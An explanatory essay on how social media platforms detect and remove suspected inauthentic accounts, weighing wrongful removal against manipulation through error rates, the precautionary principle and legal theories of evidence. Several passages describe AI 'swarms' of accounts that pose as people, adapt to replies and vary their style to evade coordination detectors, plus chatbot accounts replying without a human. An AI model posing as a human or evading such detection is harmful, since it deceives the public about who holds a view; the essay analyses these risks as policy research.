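# Automated removal of suspected inauthentic accounts: the ethics of wrongful removal, censorship and the choice of threshold

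## What inauthentic accounts are and how platforms remove them

An inauthentic account is a social media account that deceives people about who runs it, whether a person runs it at all, or whether it is independent of other accounts. Companies such as Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok remove huge numbers of accounts they suspect of this, and software makes most of the decisions. Some of those accounts belong to real people, who lose their contacts, their audience and a place to speak.

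People disagree about whether removal on this scale is justified and about how sure a platform should be before it acts. Some argue that a platform should act on reasonable suspicion, because waiting for proof lets manipulation succeed. Others argue that a suspected account should stay until the evidence is strong, because removal may silence a real person. Still others argue that a platform should decide how much evidence to require by weighing the harm of removing a genuine account against the harm of leaving a fake one up.

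### Kinds of inauthentic account

An automated account, or bot, is one that a program operates. A bot becomes inauthentic when it passes for a person, but it need not deceive anyone. In *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty*, Moore (2023) gives the example of an Islamic prayer app that was responsible for about 1.9 million tweets a day.

A sockpuppet is a false identity that a person operates by hand, typically one of several, so that one person appears to be many. Moore cites an Austrian public relations agency whose staff posted 80,000 to 100,000 comments a year under invented names, for clients that included state-owned rail and bus companies. People typed the comments, so there was no automation to detect.

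Many accounts are partly automated, so they can't be neatly classified as either bots or human-run accounts. A shopkeeper may write some posts and let a scheduling program publish the rest, and an account first run by a person may later be run entirely by a program.

A coordinated network is a group of accounts that work together while hiding the fact. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a two-tier Iranian operation in which "creator" accounts posed as people such as political scientists and "amplifier" accounts spread what they wrote. Networks often mix the other kinds of inauthentic account. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, described one in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* that promoted a US media company called The BL. Its 610 Facebook accounts included some that posed as Americans and used AI-generated faces.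 Its operators automated some of the posting and also used the authentic accounts of people living in the United States.

### What the platforms forbid

Facebook requires users to go by the name they use in everyday life and forbids a second account for the same person. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, "fake accounts" include accounts created to violate its policies and personal profiles that represent a business, an organisation or a pet, even if those profiles deceive nobody.

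X's rules focus on what accounts do. When Moore compared the platforms, Twitter let one person hold several accounts and accepted automated accounts and accounts for things other than people. *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026), a letter to British MPs from X's director of global government affairs, sets out the current rules. They prohibit unauthorised automation, identities manufactured for disruptive or deceptive ends, impersonation meant to deceive, and coordinated activity that artificially influences conversations. That wording leaves room for a pseudonym or an obvious parody, so long as the owner does not use it to deceive or disrupt.

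Facebook has used the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks since 2018. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) applies it to networks that work together to mislead people with false identities, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic. One network that Gleicher described was run by an advertising agency in Georgia that Facebook linked to the country's government. Its 39 Facebook accounts and 344 pages posed as news outlets, activist groups and political parties. Much of what they published was ordinary political comment, but Facebook removed them because their operators had hidden who they were.

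The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the record of a House of Commons hearing in March, shows that other companies use different definitions. Meta's witness, David Agranovich, gave three tests: several accounts work together, they try to mislead users, and they use false identities to do it. TikTok also requires coordination and deception, along with an attempt to manipulate public debate. X's definition is looser. Fernández described it as operating multiple accounts to artificially influence or disrupt conversations, and gave identical copied text as one example. A thousand campaigners who paste the same message under their own names fall outside Meta's definition but might meet X's, depending on how the company interprets "artificially". It is also disputed whether acting together is any sign of deception.

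### The steps of removal

To find accounts to remove, platforms first examine signals, the traces an account leaves. TikTok's witness, Ali Law, said TikTok finds networks partly through shared devices and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection). Fernández would say only that X examines "account signals and technical signals", because more detail might help people evade detection.

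A program called a classifier then combines such signals into a score for how likely the account is to be inauthentic. The platform acts if the score is above a set level, called a threshold. X has more than one threshold. According to Fernández, a high-confidence score typically triggers automatic action, while a lower one sends the case to a human reviewer. X sets its thresholds according to how severe the violation is and what the penalty would be. It also considers how many mistakes to expect, how easily a user could get a mistaken decision overturned, and how much harm a missed violation would do.

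Suspension is the heaviest penalty. X can also impose a challenge, such as a puzzle or phone check, that the account must pass to continue. It can limit how many people see the account's posts, temporarily withdraw some features or require changes to the profile. Users can often appeal, though an appeal may not repair the damage.

Before X switches on a new automated rule, staff individually review a sample of the cases it would catch. Afterwards they watch for sudden changes in the number of suspensions or in the share overturned on appeal. These checks can fail, as in March 2026, when a new spam filter at X misclassified genuine accounts for about twelve hours. Roboin's *[April 2026] A ban wave is occurring on X* (2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had restored 99% of the accounts it suspended by mistake, but without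 a total, the number of accounts in the other 1% is unknown.

### Bulk suspension and investigated takedowns

The takedowns that make the news mostly come from a different process, in which human investigators at Meta or TikTok trace a suspected network, try to establish who is behind it, and remove all of it at once. Agranovich told the Foreign Affairs Committee that this takes hours to weeks. Law compared it to a dawn police raid and said that TikTok needs a high level of certainty first. The posts themselves may break no rule, so a mistake could shut down a democratic discussion between real people.

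These investigations account for a tiny part of all removals. In written evidence to another Commons committee, Meta (2026) reported acting against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. It also described disrupting six coordinated networks, which had about 1,450 Facebook accounts between them. The periods do not match exactly, but the ratio is roughly 750,000 to one. The standard of certainty that Law described to MPs is therefore a poor guide to how platforms treat most of the accounts they remove.

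Meta trains automated detectors on the networks its investigators have taken down, so that the same operators cannot easily return. Investigators also sometimes deal with accounts in bulk. Meta reported finding about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta believes their makers were storing them for later use, since older accounts look more trustworthy than new ones. Meta acted because of how the accounts were created, before most of them had been used.

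### The scale, and why outsiders cannot check it

Fernández told the Foreign Affairs Committee that X permanently suspended 799 million accounts in 2024 for spam and platform manipulation. Edward Morello, an MP, pointed out that X has only about 600 million active users. Fernández replied that X does not count the suspended accounts among its users and stops many of them before they can post.

The letter Fernández sent six weeks later contains figures that are hard to reconcile with this one. It lists 465.9 million suspensions for "platform manipulation and spam" in the year to September 2024, and 282.6 million for "multiple accounts and coordination" in the year to September 2025. Those two years include all of 2024, but their total of 748.5 million is about 50 million lower than the figure X reported for 2024 alone. The change of category may account for the difference, but the letter includes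 no explanation.

Meta's count fell from 1.4 billion at the end of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.1 billion by the end of that year. Meta attributes such swings to the unpredictable behaviour of the people who create the accounts. The count excludes the millions of sign-ups Meta blocks each day. TikTok's US business reports blocked sign-ups separately. For the second quarter of 2026, it reported removing more than 14 million fake accounts and stopping nearly 65 million spam accounts at creation (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*). Companies' totals therefore differ partly because they count different things.

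Moore explains why outside researchers cannot determine how many accounts are inauthentic. They have no master list of real accounts, so they cannot confirm that the accounts they identify as bots are bots, or that they have found them all. They can see only an account's public activity, and dormant accounts have none. They have also depended on whatever data the companies release. Of 333 studies of bots and false accounts that Moore reviewed, 258 dealt wholly or mainly with Twitter and only 15 with Facebook or Instagram. One group of researchers estimated in 2017 that 9 to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots, while the company put false and spam accounts below 5%. The two figures measure different things, and outsiders could not tell which was more accurate.

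The companies themselves are unsure how many of their accounts are fake. Facebook told investors that it estimated duplicate and false accounts from a limited sample, using "significant judgment". Twitter identified some 515 million spam or automated accounts in 2018, more than four times its number of daily users, and still reported the same share of false accounts as the year before, under 5%. Moore concludes that independent auditors should do the counting. According to an advertising-industry analysis cited in PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*, Meta has not published its numbers of false and duplicate accounts in its filings to the US financial regulator since 2023.

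### The two kinds of error

Even an exact count of suspensions would not show how many were mistakes. A false positive is a genuine account that the platform treats as inauthentic, and a false negative is an inauthentic account that it leaves alone. The table gives invented results for a classifier run on 1,000 accounts, 50 of which are inauthentic.

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
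| Inauthentic accounts | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Genuine accounts | 19 (false positives) | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Four rates describe this result:

- The base rate is the share of all accounts examined that are inauthentic: 50 in 1,000, or 5%.
- The detection rate is the share of inauthentic accounts that the classifier flags: 40 in 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that it flags: 19 in 950, or 2%.
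- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are inauthentic: 40 in 59, or about 68%.

Almost a third of the flagged accounts belong to real people, even with a false positive rate of only 2%, because genuine accounts far outnumber fake ones. On a platform with a billion accounts, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 19 million genuine ones. The base rate of 5% is realistic for accounts in daily use. Meta (2026), in a report under the European Union's disinformation code, estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users at the end of 2025. The base rate is probably much higher among new accounts, since Meta catches many fakes within minutes of their creation. Among those accounts, the same classifier would wrongly flag fewer genuine accounts for every fake it caught.

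Companies often publish figures that are none of these four. Meta stated that its systems found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion fake accounts before any user reported them. Moore points out that Facebook calculates such percentages from the accounts it found plus the accounts users flagged, so the 99.9% leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and is not a detection rate. It also does not show how many of the 1.1 billion accounts were genuine. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in mid-2026, but these figures cover the company's enforcement in general, not the removal of fake accounts specifically.

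The threshold affects how many genuine accounts a classifier wrongly flags and how many inauthentic ones it misses. Suppose the platform in the table lowers the threshold so that the classifier flags 45 of the 50 inauthentic accounts instead of 40. The classifier would also flag genuine accounts that scored just below the old threshold, such as those of a newcomer with few contacts or an enthusiast who posts at all hours. The number of real people flagged might rise from 19 to 57. If the platform raises the threshold, fewer people lose their accounts but more inauthentic accounts remain. To reduce both kinds of error, the platform needs a better classifier.

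## The case for removing accounts on suspicion

A platform that can't improve its classifier has to choose which error to risk more often. Supporters of precaution, the view that reasonable suspicion is enough to justify removal, would rather risk removing some genuine accounts than leave more inauthentic ones up.

X adopted a rule close to this in February 2026. Nikita Bier announced that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and every account associated with it, even if the owner was only experimenting. According to Social Media Today, he advised people to hold off connecting AI agents to X, or to use its official API if they could not wait. In practice the rule permits suspension on suspicion, because X infers from an account's activity that no person is present and doesn't have to show that the account deceived or harmed anyone. In July, X removed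 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to post automatic replies. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bier's explanation that the accounts engaged with users "without a human in the loop".

### Deception about numbers

If a thousand people make the same complaint, their number is evidence that something is wrong. Any one of them might be mistaken, but a thousand are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. A network of fake accounts makes this evidence unreliable even if every post is true.

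Suppose ten people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, they judge independently, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If all ten answer yes, the odds that they are right are about 58 to 1 (1.5 multiplied by itself ten times), but if one person wrote all ten answers, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. A reader who can't tell the difference will be far too confident, even though their reasoning is sound.

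Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect AI to make such deception more convincing. They use "swarm" to mean a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, vary what they write and adapt to replies with little human supervision. A swarm could promote one view in communities that usually disagree, making it appear to have support on all sides. Real people who believed this might repeat the view and add to its apparent support.

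Institutions also judge public opinion by how many people express a view. *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, by the law professor Tim Wu, describes how someone used bots and stolen identities in 2017 to send the US communications regulator comments from more than 100,000 supposed members of the public. The comments all opposed federal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat traffic equally. Journalists and election monitors who use social media to gauge public opinion can make the same mistake as the reader of ten fake answers.

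Fact-checking does not help when the posts contain no false statements. In August 2026, X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that about 200 of them posted against AI data centres. Opposition to a data centre is a legitimate opinion, and the deception was about who held it.

Wrongful removals also distort the count, since each one excludes a genuine user. In the invented example of 1,000 accounts, removing every flagged account would make the count more accurate overall by cutting the inauthentic share from 5% to about 1%. But the count might become less accurate on a particular subject if the 19 genuine accounts removed were all on one side of a dispute. The concern about numbers also gives a platform no reason to remove openly automated accounts, such as a prayer app, because nobody mistakes them for a crowd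 of people. Yet X's rule exempts these accounts only if they use the official interface.

### Flooding and harassment

Wu's essay suggests that fake accounts silence people. This is a reply to the main objection to removal, which is that removal can silence a real person. American free-speech law developed when publishing was difficult and the main danger was a government that punished speakers. Now almost anyone can publish, and listeners' attention is scarce. Someone who wants to suppress an opinion can bury it under other material while leaving its supporters free to speak, a technique known as flooding or "reverse censorship".

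Wu's main example is China. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that its government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. The comments mostly praise the country or its revolutionary history instead of arguing with critics. This changes the subject and leaves readers less time for anything else.

Harassment targets the speaker instead of the audience. Wu credits the Russian government with pioneering the "troll army", paid staff and volunteers who abuse the government's critics while hiding its involvement. Its targets have included journalists in Finland who favoured joining NATO. The American writer Lindy West, who eventually quit Twitter over constant abuse, described the message to the target as "you are outnumbered". Fake accounts let a few people send that message when it is untrue. Schroeder and colleagues warn that an AI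 swarm could tailor abuse to each victim and make it look spontaneous. The victim might leave public life before a monitoring team could establish that the abusive accounts were fake.

If this is right, a platform that leaves suspected accounts alone may be protecting one person's speech at the expense of another's. But much of Wu's evidence concerns real people. He gives no indication that West's abusers were fake, and he reports that as many as two million people are paid to post for the Chinese Communist Party. A program that looks for automation would miss them. Wu thinks platforms should do more to protect speakers from harassment, but he admits that the remedies are unclear, and he does not discuss how sure a platform should be before it suspends anyone. A response published by the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that government censorship is still the primary evil, and that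 flooding and trolling look so important only because American courts have restrained censorship so well.

### Speed and cost

Fake accounts are cheap to make, and Schroeder and colleagues note that private sellers offer influence operations at remarkably low prices. Proving that accounts are fake is slow. Meta's investigations take hours to weeks, while an election happens on a fixed date and a rumour that a bank is failing could empty it in a day. A platform that waits until it is certain may remove a network only after people have voted or withdrawn their money.

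AI could also make proof harder to obtain. Programs that detect coordinated accounts generally look for behaviour too similar to be independent, such as identical messages posted at the same moment. An AI swarm could give each account its own face, slang and posting hours. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Mali and Ethiopia, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which small AI models on ordinary computers reduced the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of an invented person. As of October 2026, however, they saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and they expect teams of people assisted by AI to come first.

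If fake accounts become harder to tell from real ones, a platform that waits for strong evidence will catch fewer of them, and one that lowers its threshold in response will suspend more real people. The growing skill of those who run fake accounts is a reason to worry about manipulation in general, but it does not make an ambiguous account more likely to be fake than the signals already indicate.

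A platform can act early without lowering its standard of proof if it can find evidence of how the accounts were made, as Meta did with the mass-produced accounts from Pakistan. The argument from speed therefore supports a lower standard only when better evidence will not arrive in time.

### Judging behaviour instead of truth

To remove a fake network, a platform needs to decide only who runs the accounts and whether they are independent. Removing false statements would require it to decide what is true, which is often disputed in politics. Schroeder and colleagues favour looking at behaviour because it spares companies and regulators from acting as a "central arbiter of truth". The same rule can apply to networks of the left and the right, and to a network that publishes only accurate news.

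Behaviour and content are hard to separate completely. Schroeder and colleagues also want to detect when accounts begin to tell similar stories, which requires analysing what people say, but members of a genuine political movement tell the same story at the same time too.

A platform can also judge behaviour and still require strong evidence, as TikTok says its investigators do, so judging behaviour is not by itself a reason for a low threshold. It may make errors less damaging to public debate, because a platform that ignores opinions has less opportunity to favour one side. If its mistakes fell evenly across opinions, they would leave fewer people in the debate without changing the balance of opinion, but they would harm the people wrongly removed just as much.

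### Constant detection with outside checks

Schroeder and colleagues share many of these worries, but they do not propose suspending accounts on suspicion alone. In a paper that circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *Science* in January 2026, they put "always-on" detection first. Platforms would continuously scan live traffic for patterns of coordination that would be statistically unlikely if the accounts were independent. The researchers call these patterns "imperfect fingerprints" and acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns, which often come in sudden bursts, are hard to distinguish from malicious ones.

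The proposal therefore includes checks on the detectors. Public audits would examine how they work, and researchers would test them against simulated swarms. Companies would have to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic activity, and there would be a process for dealing with false positives. Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to offer users optional tools that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm.

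The paper would require platforms to take these measures rather than rely on their goodwill. Fake accounts inflate the activity figures on which advertising revenue depends, so a platform may profit from leaving them up. Platforms that failed to comply could lose access to advertising markets or app stores. However, the paper warns that a government could use a badly designed mandate to punish platforms selectively, and that people may falsely accuse genuine users of being bots in order to discredit them.

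None of these measures determines the score at which a platform should suspend an account. A platform could run detectors continuously, submit to every audit and still suspend only the clearest cases. Schroeder and colleagues say the aim is to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered, since no defence will stop all of it.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which has a long history in environmental policy, holds that a decision-maker should act before the evidence is conclusive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) distinguishes weak and strong versions of the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*.

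The Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. By the same reasoning, a platform would not need to be certain that an account is fake before acting against it, if the threat is serious and the measure is cost-effective.

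Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak version, but it doesn't justify much. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so weak evidence of a danger might lead to more research, stronger evidence to a public warning, and still stronger evidence to regulation. A platform with several thresholds, as X has, could do the same and suspend only the highest-scoring accounts. Harm to genuine users would count in deciding whether a measure was cost-effective.

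The strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Some statements of it also shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, places that burden on whoever proposes a risky activity. The equivalent for a platform would be to suspend any account that might be part of a harmful network unless its owner could show that it was genuine.

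X has moved some of the burden of proof to users. Hutchinson (2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*) reports that X now asks accounts it suspects of being bots to submit a selfie video or use a phone's face or fingerprint recognition. The check is easy for many people, and it gives wrongly suspected users a way to respond that immediate suspension does not.

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option usually carries risks. A government that delays a new medicine until it is sure the medicine is safe protects patients from side effects but lets others die for lack of treatment. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more burning of coal. If the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both nuclear power and the ban on it.

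A platform that leaves a suspected account up may help someone manipulate an election, but taking it down may silence a voter or a journalist. Removal may also affect people whose own accounts are left alone. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite Uganda, where the government blocked social media during the 2021 general election in response to the removal of accounts linked to it.

Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They tend to notice the ones that come easily to mind. A report about a foreign bot farm can make manipulation seem the only danger, and a story about a grandmother locked out of her photographs can do the same for wrongful removal.

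### Irreversible harm

Defenders of precaution reply that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a post on an advocacy group's blog, compares offshore oil drilling, which risks catastrophic and irreversible harm, with saving energy, which carries no appreciable risk. The precautionary principle does give guidance in such a case, since only one course could lead to disaster.

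Sunstein himself sees merit in giving irreversible harm extra weight. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a narrower principle, under which it can be worth accepting some harm to prevent an irreversible loss while more information comes in. For a platform, that harm would be the inconvenience to genuine users whom it suspends for a few days. A platform that wrongly suspends a suspected network before an election can restore the accounts, but it can't rerun the vote if it waits and the network changes the result.

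This reply depends on two factual claims. One is that manipulation by fake accounts does grave harm. The evidence for that is disputed, and Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter. If the harm is usually small, the platform is removing genuine users' accounts to prevent very little harm.

The other claim is that the platform can repair a wrongful removal. Restoring an account may bring back its contacts and old posts, but the owner can't recover the time spent unable to post. When the date of an event is fixed, an appeal can succeed too late, just as proof can arrive too late. A campaigner who loses an account a week before an election and recovers it a week afterwards has lost the chance to address voters before they vote. In that case there is irreversible harm on both sides, and Sunstein's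 objection applies again.

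## The case for keeping accounts until the evidence is strong

Supporters of inclusion, the view that a doubtful account should stay until the evidence against it is strong, agree that platforms should remove accounts they have identified as fake. They object to removing accounts on suspicion because of what a real person loses if the suspicion is wrong.

### What people lose

Someone suspended from X can still write elsewhere, but their followers are on X. They also lose their groups, their private messages and any contacts they can't reach another way. A self-employed person may lose the way customers find them. Many accounts also hold years of photographs and letters that the owner never copied.

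When a platform removes an account, the audience loses posts it had chosen to read, and sometimes it loses evidence. A video of an attack on civilians may exist only on the account of the person who filmed it.

Lamo and Calo (2019) argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* that people speak through bots, so removing an automated account can silence a person. Their example is @MagicRealismBot, which posts ideas for stories and may or may not be automated. For an artist, that uncertainty can be part of the work. The argument supports keeping bots that entertain or inform, but it gives little reason to keep 500 false supporters run by one person. That person can make the same case under one name and would lose only the false impression of wide support.

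The reply therefore answers anyone who would protect accounts that a platform has correctly identified as deceptive, but it does not answer the complaint about false positives, because those accounts belong to real people who have deceived nobody.

### Anonymity and proving that one is human

A critic of an authoritarian government may go to prison for posting under their own name. They might instead open a new account with an invented name and no photograph, hide their location, follow nobody who could identify them and write about little except politics. A false account run by the government could look the same. Dissidents who share a phone may also resemble a coordinated network, because shared devices are one of the signals platforms examine. The precautions that hide dissidents from the police can therefore make a classifier more likely to flag them.

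American courts have long protected anonymous speech, partly for the sake of such people. Lamo and Calo describe how the Supreme Court in 1958 stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had faced threats and economic harm when their names became known. In 1960 the court struck down a rule requiring handbills to carry a name and address, and in 1995 it struck down a similar rule for campaign leaflets in Ohio. But the court later upheld a Washington State law that let officials release the names of people who signed referendum petitions.

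Lamo and Calo write about laws that require bots to disclose that they are automated, such as the one California passed in 2018. They imagine a Twitter account that often posts eccentric criticism of local politicians. One of the politicians, who is seeking re-election, suspects that the account is a bot and reports it to a prosecutor, who can investigate only by finding whoever is behind it. If the critic is a real person, they lose their anonymity even though the suspicion was wrong, because no official procedure lets them prove that they are human without revealing who they are.

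Lamo and Calo suggest that a platform or a trusted third party could certify that an account belongs to a person without using the person's real name, and that the law could penalise people who try to silence someone by falsely reporting them as a bot. In 2019 an accused person could still show they were human by holding a conversation. Lamo and Calo expected this to become harder as bots improved, and chatbots now converse well enough to make it a poor test. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* adds that imprecise labelling laws could suppress the voices that legislators want to protect.

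A platform that asks suspected users to prove they are human creates a similar problem. When X asks a dissident for a selfie video, the dissident must show their face or risk losing the account. American courts usually require evidence first when someone sues an anonymous speaker for defamation. Under the most common standards, the plaintiff must try to notify the speaker, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The court then weighs the harm to each side before it orders anyone to reveal the speaker's name. Supporters of inclusion want platforms to follow the same order, with the accuser producing evidence before the accused has to reveal anything.

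These rules bind governments and courts, while X is a private company that can choose whom to host. This objection defeats the argument as a claim about American constitutional law, but not as a moral argument, since a dissident whose identity leaks from a company's records faces the same police. The objection is also weaker when a government influences what a company removes. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, summarises the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba's account of how corporate and state power converge in automated moderation.

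A private host that gives a reason for excluding someone also takes on a duty to have grounds for that reason. A café owner may be free to turn a customer away without explanation, but should not call the customer a thief without evidence. A platform that suspends someone for inauthentic behaviour likewise accuses them of deception.

### Ten guilty and one innocent

Criminal law has long faced the question of how good those grounds must be. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". By the same reasoning, it is better for a platform to miss ten fake accounts than to remove one genuine account.

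The classifier in the earlier example of 1,000 accounts missed 10 fake accounts and flagged 19 genuine ones. Under Blackstone's ratio, it could have wrongly flagged only one. If the same classifier examined 1,000 newly created accounts, half of them fake, it would miss 100 fakes and wrongly flag 10 genuine accounts. That is a ratio of ten to one, even though neither the classifier nor its threshold has changed.

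*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) explains that the ratio of errors a standard of proof produces in trials depends on how well juries distinguish guilty from innocent defendants and on how many defendants are guilty. Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio therefore doesn't mean, as many people think, that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% certain (ten out of eleven). A fixed ratio is also a poor target for a platform, which could improve its ratio simply by catching fewer fakes.

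Few people take the number literally. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* treats it as shorthand for a general preference for wrongly acquitting over wrongly convicting. That preference assumes that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, argues that the principle became prominent largely because death was once the only penalty for many crimes, and finds no fully persuasive justification for it today. Bastian, in *Aversion to Error*, reports that Americans, however, consider the two mistakes equally bad.

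Defenders of removal can add that a suspension is not a punishment. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson helps explain why this matters by comparing the loss from acting on a false belief with the loss from failing to act on a true one. Society regards punishing an innocent person as far worse than freeing a guilty one, so it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. When an injured person sues for compensation, wrongly ruling against the defendant is only somewhat worse than wrongly ruling against the injured person, so the claim need only be more probable than not.

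Most suspensions are more like a lawsuit than a criminal trial, so the reply defeats the demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt before every suspension. It is less convincing for a permanent ban that ends someone's livelihood, because the loss from a mistake is much larger.

### The gatecrasher

If the civil standard only requires a probability above 50%, the hypothetical classifier's flags meet it, because about 68% of the accounts it flagged were inauthentic. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a probability of this kind is enough, and their best-known example is a civil case.

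Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether spectator A paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501, so the organisers should apparently win if they sue A for the price of admission. But they could win the same case against every other spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid.

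Cohen blames the use of ordinary probability, in which the two sides' chances of being right must add up to one, so any weakness in A's case strengthens the organisers' case. He would instead ask how strong a case each side has made. The only evidence the organisers have offered about A is that A was there.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a case in which only ten of the 1,000 people at a stadium bought tickets and the rest broke in. It seems wrong to convict John, who was in the crowd, just because 99% of the crowd broke in. Yet it seems fine to convict him on a video that shows him breaking in, even if such videos are also wrong 1% of the time. If this is right, a platform can't meet the objection to relying on statistics alone merely by raising its threshold to 99%.

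Thomson explains the difference by asking what caused the evidence. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That figure has no causal connection with the accident. A witness who thought the taxi looked red would provide what Thomson calls "individualized" evidence, because the taxi's color would explain what the witness saw. Such evidence need not make the conclusion more probable than the statistic does, and eyewitnesses are often unreliable. Thomson values it because it offers some guarantee of the conclusion. If a jury relies only on the share of taxis and reaches a true verdict, it does so by luck.

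Enoch and colleagues propose a test they call sensitivity, which a belief passes if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, there would probably have been no video of him breaking in, and the court would have acquitted him. But a court that relied on the 99% figure would still have convicted him, because almost everyone else would have broken in regardless.

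### From the stadium to the suspended account

Suppose a platform finds that 95% of the accounts created through a certain internet provider last month are fake, and it suspends all the accounts created that way, including a nurse's. The decision fails Thomson's test because nothing the nurse did caused the other accounts to be fake. It also fails the sensitivity test because the platform would have suspended the nurse's account whether or not it was genuine.

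Now suppose the platform suspends an account because it posted exactly once a minute for three days without a break. A program would explain that pattern, and a person typing by hand would almost certainly not have produced it. The pattern is individualised evidence, and a conclusion based on it is sensitive.

Each signal should be judged by whether a genuine owner would probably have left a different trace, and other facts about an account pass this test less easily. A new user with few contacts and no photograph shares those features with many fakes, but a genuine newcomer would have them anyway. The features only place the account in a group where fakes are common, so relying on them is much like relying on the internet provider.

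A good trace can also prove a fact other than the one in dispute. Mrs Smith saw that the vehicle was a taxi, which is individualised evidence about the kind of vehicle but not about which company ran it. Similarly, posting once a minute shows that a program runs an account, but not that the owner is deceiving anyone. To show deception, the platform might need evidence that one operator presents dozens of accounts as different people.

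A classifier's score doesn't show these distinctions, since a score of 95% might come mainly from an account's own behaviour or mainly from the accounts it is associated with. A platform that took the argument seriously could use group features to decide which accounts to examine, and suspend only those with incriminating evidence specific to them.

That policy might reduce accuracy. Enoch and colleagues raise this problem against their own theory. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. One convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, and the other also uses statistical evidence and convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Likewise, if data about internet providers helped a platform suspend fewer genuine users, genuine users would have good reason to want the platform to use it. This argument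 refutes the claim that statistical evidence is always unfair to the individual.

Enoch and colleagues still see a practical reason for courts to avoid statistical evidence. If a court will convict John of gatecrashing whether or not he buys a ticket, he has no reason to buy one. A platform that suspends everyone who uses a certain provider also gives those users no reason to follow its rules. But most users never consider running a fake account, so the incentive matters less on a platform than at the stadium gate. Where the incentive is missing, Enoch and colleagues see no practical objection to statistical evidence. They add that there may be nothing suspect about using it to take precautions. A platform might therefore rely on group statistics to ask users to solve a puzzle, but need more than that before accusing someone of deception.

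The philosophical dispute remains open. The legal scholar Michael Pardo thinks the important property is safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him and still doubt that theories of knowledge should determine legal policy. The nurse's suspension also does poorly on safety, because one in twenty accounts in the same group is genuine.

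### What digital rights groups ask for

Digital rights groups put more weight on reliable procedures than on theories of evidence. In April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, platforms were relying more heavily on software to moderate posts. York and McSherry (2020), in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, set out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in the United States. EFF wanted companies to promise to restore human review, and warned that protocols adopted in a crisis often outlast it. It noted that Twitter was issuing only temporary suspensions at the time, which limited the harm from mistakes.

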